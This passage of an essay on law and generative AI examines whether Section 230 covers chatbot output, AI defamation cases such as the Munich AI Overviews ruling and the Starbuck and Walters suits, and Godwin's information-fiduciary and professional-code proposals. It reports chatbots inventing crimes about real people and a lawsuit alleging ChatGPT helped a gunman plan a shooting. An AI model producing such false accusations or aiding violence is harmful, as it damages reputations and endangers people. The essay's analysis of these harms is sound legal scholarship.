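The example of the landscaper from the gardening forum, whom a user falsely accused of stealing deposits, can also serve as a test case for chatbots. Applying Cox's questions to chatbots is an inference, since neither Cox nor Godwin was discussing them in 2020.

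Suppose first that a search engine lists the forum post and displays its opening line. Section 230 protects the search engine, because the forum user created the accusation and putting a link to it at the top of a page adds nothing to the libel. Ryan likewise says in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that Google generally cannot be liable for retrieving and displaying material it did not create.

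If a customer asks a chatbot about the landscaper and it quotes the post word for word, naming the forum, the forum user is still the source of the accusation. But the third question needs more care, because the chatbot has chosen the sentence and added its own words around it. If it introduces the quote with "several customers report" instead of the accurate "one forum user claims," it adds something false, and the chatbot's maker would be responsible for that addition.

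Now suppose there is no such post and the chatbot says the landscaper has a conviction for fraud. Nobody else wrote that, so the company whose software composed it fails the first question and Section 230 does not protect it. A customer who only asked whether he was honest supplied no part of the accusation. If she had asked the chatbot to make up a conviction and then published the result, she would be liable too, but the company would still be partly responsible, which is enough to deny it protection.

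Finally, an AI search summary attributes another firm's conviction to the landscaper. Every page it draws on may be accurate. The false statement exists only because the software combined them, so the search company at least developed it and arguably created it.

A court in Munich decided a similar case on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The software had confused them with disreputable companies and made connections found in none of the linked sources, according to a July 2026 post on Techdirt. The court issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land reports the court's three reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave people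 harmed by false AI output with no remedy. Google argued that "people can dig deeper and verify", The Decoder (2026) reports, but the court rejected this.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) finds the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability new. The court's result matches the answer Cox's questions give, but the court was applying German law, and its ruling does not bind American judges. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. The publishers also could not simply enforce a German defamation judgment in an American court because, as Kosseff pointed out in the Slate debate, a federal statute requires such judgments to satisfy both the First Amendment and Section 230.

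### Does Section 230 cover generative AI?

Cox himself told Marketplace, in *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), that the statute is based on the premise that whoever creates content is liable for it, and that chatbots plainly create content. His interviewer raised the case of a law professor whom ChatGPT had accused of sexually harassing a student, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Cox thought Section 230 clearly gave no protection in that case, and said that "people in the end are going to be responsible, not algorithms."

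Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, disagreed with him in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that Section 230 already protects services whose algorithms select and augment other people's material, and that generative AI is not exceptional enough to need a different rule. GZERO Media quotes her claim that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", and notes her concession that this would be hard to prove in court. The claim is mostly untrue, which is why it would be hard to prove. If one chatbot answers a question correctly and another answers it with a libel, the question can't explain the difference.

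Miers has a stronger argument when users set out to cause trouble. She told Reason, in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. In the same article, Eric Goldman suggests that the law may come to treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

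Public Knowledge, Godwin's former employer, agrees with Cox on the law. In *Sorry Sydney*, it also argues that Congress should not create a new liability shield for chatbots, because the public would bear the costs of a barely tested technology while companies took the profits. It still defends Section 230 for platforms in *Section 230 Is Way More Than Just a Social Media Liability Shield* (2026).

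Godwin's reasoning supports the same combination. He praised the statute's "bright-line" distinction between what users originate and what a service originates, and thought Backpage had crossed that line. The distinction also explains why the law is tolerable to victims, since the landscaper can still sue the user who lied about him. When a chatbot invents the lie, there is no such user, so if Section 230 protected the company, he could sue nobody. The Munich court gave the same argument as its third reason.

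Some of Godwin's other arguments favor protecting AI companies from liability. Nobody at OpenAI can read every answer before ChatGPT gives it, just as nobody at Facebook can read every post. Matt Perault, who also thinks Section 230 does not reach some uses of generative AI, asks in Lawfare whether the resulting lawsuits will favor companies with large legal teams, and Godwin would ask the same question. These are reasons to want a new protection, but they do not make the chatbot's words somebody else's, as Section 230 requires.

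In his writings, Godwin gives no guidance on how far a summary may depart from its source before the summarizer counts as having developed it. He also does not settle who should be liable when one company builds a model and another puts it on its website, or when a hobbyist modifies a free model at home.

### Bills and lawsuits

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims "involving the use or provision of generative AI". Reason (2023) inferred that the two senators thought the protection already existed, since otherwise they would not need to remove it, but legislators often pass laws to settle a doubt. The bill's wording was so broad that a forum might have lost its protection for a user's libel if it had used AI to translate it. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* warned that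 no company would dare offer a tool that wrote fiction. The bill did not pass. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin have since led a push to repeal or rewrite Section 230 altogether, mainly over children's safety.

On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He says that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, tied him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams recognized "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage of the case on ordinary defamation precedents. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. His source is the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence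 because a program that makes up crimes can also make up claims about its own design. The judge nevertheless would not rule the theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

### What the First Amendment would leave

Without Section 230, a chatbot's maker would still have the First Amendment, which would probably protect it best against a government that tried to dictate what chatbots may say about politics. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that the alternative is to let officials decide which answers people may receive. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that government control of information is the largest danger here, but she rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the view that none of it is. Judges have not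 settled the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

Speech can still be defamatory, so the First Amendment helps a defendant here mainly by making the plaintiff prove fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. This test is hard to apply to chatbots because usually no employee has seen the sentence before the user does, so a court must look for fault in how the company built the system or in what it did after a complaint. Starbuck tries to show such fault by alleging deliberate bias, though his source for that claim is flimsy. The landscaper, as a private person, would generally need to show only negligence.

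OpenAI has already won one such case without relying on Section 230. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him. Franks could cite the ruling as an example of a weak case failing without Section 230, though Godwin could point out that the case took almost two years.

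Suits over physical harm raise a different problem because the chatbot's answers may be true. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI replies that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

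The last point has a precedent in print. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It also said that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, though the publisher in this case had not written the book itself.

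## Professional duties for companies that hold data and build AI

From 2018 Godwin argued that technology companies should owe the people whose data they hold duties like those a doctor owes patients, and in 2024 he argued much the same about AI. A doctor owes patients a duty of care that a publisher does not owe its readers, so the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia would have had a better claim against a doctor who had told them what to eat. Both times Godwin wanted the industry to agree on a code of ethics first, and lawmakers to build on it later.

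### Trustees of personal data

The idea came from Jack Balkin, whose free-speech triangle Godwin had also adopted. A fiduciary must act in another person's interest because that person has to trust the fiduciary and cannot easily check what the fiduciary does. Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in Nextgov's *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016) that people now confide in online services with no guarantee that the companies will not abuse their trust. Balkin calls such a company an information fiduciary and would give it duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. For a map app, care would mean keeping a driver's location history secure, confidentiality would mean not selling it to her employer, and loyalty would mean not sending her on a longer route because a restaurant had paid to have drivers pass it.

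Godwin wrote about this in Slate in November 2018, after a run of bad press for Facebook. He urged the company's leaders to drop the public-relations spin and work on a new legal framework. *It’s Time to Reframe Our Relationship With Facebook* (RealClearPolicy, 2018) reprinted the passage.

His main addition was that the whole industry should write the rules together, because outsiders can hold a company to a code that its competitors share. Facebook was then setting up its Oversight Board, a tribunal that reviews its decisions about content, and people associated with the Board kept telling Godwin that privacy was not its job. He objected on Techdirt in May 2020 that a company can always change its internal rules. He compared such rules to Wittgenstein's "private language", which only its speaker could understand, so nobody else could correct him.

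In *A Facebook request*, a Los Angeles Times article, Godwin (2019) set out what the code should contain. Companies should not pass a person's data to other companies without her "knowing, particular consent", or to governments that ignore due process. They should not serve her false or misleading content. They should also owe these duties to people who never signed up, because Facebook collects data on them too.

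Including everybody is generous, but it makes the duty of loyalty harder to apply. A lawyer can be loyal to her client because she does not have to be loyal to the client's opponent. If a man asks a chatbot to find his former wife's new address, the company cannot be loyal to both of them. It can still keep her address confidential, and confidentiality is probably the duty that matters most to her.

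In Techdirt's *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It (Part 3)* (2018), Godwin connected privacy with free speech by proposing that information fiduciaries also have a privilege against routine disclosure of user data. He cited *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court let a civil-rights organization refuse to give the state its membership lists because exposure would have endangered the members. The blog post *Professional Conduct Standards for Social Media* (2018) quotes his suggestion that companies with a fiduciary duty might have standing to defend their users' rights in the same way. A federal judge in Seattle denied Microsoft this kind of standing in 2017, letting it challenge government secrecy orders on its own behalf but not assert its customers' rights against unreasonable searches.

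Godwin thought doctors and lawyers had already reconciled privacy with speech, since they keep their clients' secrets and generally have to tell them the truth. But a lawyer's duty of honesty covers what she says herself, while most of what people read on Facebook comes from other users. To promise that none of it was misleading, Facebook would have to judge every post, which Godwin did not want the law to require. The duty suits a chatbot better because the company's own software writes the answers.

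### How a code gets its force

When a reader asked who would enforce these duties, Godwin replied on Techdirt that he did not want licensing boards for technology companies, because they would end "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a product without asking first. He pointed to the Society of Professional Journalists, whose code has influence even though reporters don't need a license. A journalist who ignores the code loses credibility and has a weaker defense if sued for libel. Godwin expected a technology code to start the same way, by giving people a common language for criticizing companies. Legislatures could then write its duties into law, and eventually companies might go to court on their users' behalf.

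The comparison with journalism is optimistic, because reporters publish their work. Readers can compare two newspapers' accounts of a fire, but people cannot see what companies do with their location data, so a company that misuses the data has less reason to fear for its reputation.

Godwin also wavered over whether the duty should be voluntary. In November 2018 he wrote that the fiduciary relationship "ought to be imposed on platforms", but by April 2019 he was telling companies they could adopt a code on their own. The blogger who quoted his Slate article liked the voluntary version and rejected any role for government. Some senators preferred to start with a law. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want Internet Companies to Be Liable for Data* describes a 2018 bill by Senator Brian Schatz, who called the duty "data care" because he thought "fiduciary" had too many other legal meanings. The bill did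 not pass.

### Deleting a chatbot account

In July 2018, Godwin divided the privacy questions about Facebook into three levels. Level 1 covers what a user has posted, Level 2 covers what the company has inferred about the user, and Level 3 covers who the company shares that information with. Applying these levels to chatbots is an inference, because Godwin was writing only about Facebook.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about leaving her husband and later deletes her account. At Level 1, she wants her own messages erased. Godwin thought Facebook had already accepted that much, but he noted that other people might have shared what a user posted. If the woman had sent one of her conversations to a friend, the company would have to decide whether to delete the friend's copy too.

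At Level 2, the company may have inferred from her questions that she is short of money and will probably file for divorce by spring, though she never said so. Godwin wrote that such inferences were "Facebook's data, not mine", because Facebook had generated them. The fiduciary model he adopted four months later supports the opposite view, since a lawyer must keep even her own private notes about a client confidential. Training also has no obvious place in his levels. If the company trained a newer model on the conversations, those conversations slightly changed a vast number of values inside it, and nobody can simply find and remove her share.

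At Level 3, her husband's lawyer or the police may ask for whatever is left. Deleting the account may not erase the messages. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by newspapers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The company had to keep saving new ones until September. Godwin's privilege would not necessarily have prevented this, since a company can store a record without disclosing it, but it would have made the stored chats less useful to anyone else.

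A privilege can also hurt people who have good reasons to seek the protected information. The widow who is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, for example, needs to know what ChatGPT told the gunman. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for clients who want help with a crime. It also belongs to the client, so a lawyer cannot use it to hide malpractice from that client. Godwin asked only for protection against "routine" disclosure, and a sensible version of his proposal would need both limits.

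### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known critics of Balkin's idea are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, who teaches law at Columbia. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) argues that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If Facebook earns more when a user scrolls for longer than is good for her, its directors cannot put both her and the shareholders first. LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes Khan and Pozen as saying the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms.

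Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, answers the Delaware point in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. He argues that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, much as a pollution limit does. Balkin gave a similar reply that year. Investment managers already owe duties to their clients while working for companies with shareholders. A legislature could also settle the matter in one sentence, as a 2019 New York privacy bill tried to do by providing that the duty to consumers would override any duty to shareholders.

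That seems to answer the objection when a statute imposes the duty, but it is a weaker answer for Godwin's plan, in which the code comes before the statute. Directors who gave up revenue to honor a voluntary code could not say that the law required it. They would have to argue that good behavior is profitable in the long run. Delaware courts usually accept such judgments, but the directors might stop believing this one after a quarter of poor results.

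Khan and Pozen's other objection is harder to answer. They think the basic problem is a business model built on surveillance, and that talk of fiduciaries encourages complacency about it. Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that supporters of the fiduciary idea had suggested the biggest companies would not have to change their business models fundamentally. A doctor who treated patients for free and made a living by selling advertisers access to them would not be a very convincing fiduciary. If a duty of loyalty forbids that arrangement, Facebook would have to give up much of its advertising. Otherwise, users gain little from the duty. Balkin can fairly say that he never offered the duties as a complete cure. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he presents them as a counterweight to the companies' "bad incentives" and also recommends stronger competition law.

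Godwin is not well placed to help him, because he has treated complaints about targeted advertising as complaints about capitalism. In 2020 he did condemn the "manipulative targeting" of deceptive content, but did not say at what point targeting becomes manipulative. The problem is smaller for a chatbot whose users pay for it, because the company can make money by serving them well, but it returns when the chatbot carries advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026.

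### Medicine before the licence

For *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), Reason asked seven writers what AI resembles. Godwin chose the beginnings of modern medicine. In the early 19th century, he writes, medicine was advancing quickly, but quacks and snake-oil salesmen were as common as serious practitioners, and patients rarely knew enough to tell them apart. The free market failed to reward good work. Doctors responded by demanding better scientific training and writing codes of ethics, which gave them fixed reference points while their knowledge kept changing.

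He thinks AI is at the earlier stage, with a market that has not yet "sorted between high-quality AI work products" and confidently stated fabrications. He also mentions risks to privacy and copyright. He proposes a code that ordinary people can read, starting with "First do no harm" and adding autonomy, privacy and equity. He says society can decide "whether—and how—to regulate" once the industry has earned a reputation for ethical practice. His position was moderate among the contributors. Zach Weissmueller, a producer at the magazine, warned that AI rules might repeat the mistakes of nuclear regulation, and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey ended her piece by telling readers to watch out for regulation.

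Godwin makes a historical error that doesn't affect his argument. He says that Mary Shelley knew what Luigi Galvani and Joseph Lister believed about electricity and muscles. Galvani did make dead frogs' legs twitch, but Lister, who became known for antiseptic surgery, was born in 1827, nine years after *Frankenstein* was published.

Godwin makes a more important mistake about the professional codes, which he says rested on four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out those four only in 1979. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 told patients that their obedience to a doctor's prescriptions should be "prompt and implicit", which is nearly the opposite of autonomy. Much of the pressure for informed consent came from outside the profession. Judges developed it in lawsuits,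 and Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A code that AI companies wrote by themselves might likewise protect the companies' dignity more than their users' rights. In his 2019 article, Godwin partly guards against this by asking companies to hold open forums where critics could challenge the code.

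The code did not separate doctors from quacks by itself either. It discouraged doctors from working with quacks, but many states had repealed their licensing laws by then, so quacks could keep practising. States began to bring licensing back in the 1870s. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had practised for years but whose diploma the state health board rejected. Godwin wrote in 2019 that states had made compliance with the codes a condition of getting a license, but his 2024 essay leaves this step out. He wants the order that medicine achieved, but without the licensing that helped greatly to produce it.

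He is right about the sequence, at least in America, where the doctors' code came about thirty years before the new licensing laws. But patients were still exposed to quacks during those years.

There were also many sets of AI principles by 2024. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had counted 84 by 2019. That year Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, noted that many closely resembled the principles of medical ethics and argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that this approach would not work for AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, have long experience of applying "do no harm" in practice, and answer to courts and medical boards. AI developers had none of these to the same degree.

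A small experiment also suggests that publishing a code of ethics changes little. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software developers and students a series of ethical dilemmas and asked some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. This made no detectable difference to their answers. The experiment could not test what Godwin had in mind, a code that customers and competitors would cite against a company for years.

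### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma wants to adopt the part of the medical model that Godwin leaves out, by requiring a license for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would undergo standard training and follow mandatory technical and ethical rules that the profession itself would develop and enforce. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

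Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced during the pandemic, some within four weeks, to diagnose Covid-19 and predict its spread. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. Buyers badly needed help and could not judge what they were buying, which is close to the market Godwin describes.

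Godwin places the duty on the company, while Sharma places it on the engineer because she thinks companies press engineers to cut corners. Licensing engineers has an advantage over a corporate code, since an engineer with a license to protect has a good reason to refuse a dangerous order. Her employer also cannot easily replace her with someone who will obey, because any replacement would also risk losing a license.

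AI engineers do not yet form a profession in this sense. They share much of their knowledge, but no professional body can expel them, and they owe their first loyalty to an employer. Sharma wants to create the profession, much as 19th-century doctors had to create theirs. But individual responsibility is usually harder to assign in AI than in surgery, because hundreds of people may work on one model, and a manager who writes no code may choose the release date. Licensing boards also tend to protect existing license holders. Godwin's rejection of licensing in 2020 would apply to her plan, and his older arguments suggest a further objection he has not made, that a license to build software that writes is uncomfortably like a license to own a printing press.

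### Statutes before a code

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both without waiting for the industry to agree. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

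This only partly reverses Godwin's order. Several AI companies had published their own safety frameworks since 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The states turned an existing practice into a duty, which is roughly what Godwin says happened with doctors. However, the companies had not agreed on what the frameworks should contain.

California's SB 53 addresses that gap. Each company still writes its own framework, but it must explain how it uses the industry's agreed best practices, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Godwin complained that a company could always rewrite its private rules. Under SB 53 it still can, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

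Both laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 covers risks such as a model helping to kill more than fifty people, but it doesn't help the woman who deleted her chatbot account or the hospital that bought a bad diagnostic tool. That leaves many cases that a code of the kind Godwin wanted could cover.

Free-speech groups are wary of state AI laws in general. FIRE, which defends free expression, discusses them alongside the Communications Decency Act, though a requirement to publish a safety plan is very different from a ban on indecent speech. FIRE also recalls that the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling against that act left Godwin wondering whether to retire. He was reacting to a victory, and his reaction does not show what he thinks of AI regulation. He appears to have published nothing about either state's law, and his 2024 essay is still the newest piece on his Reason author page.
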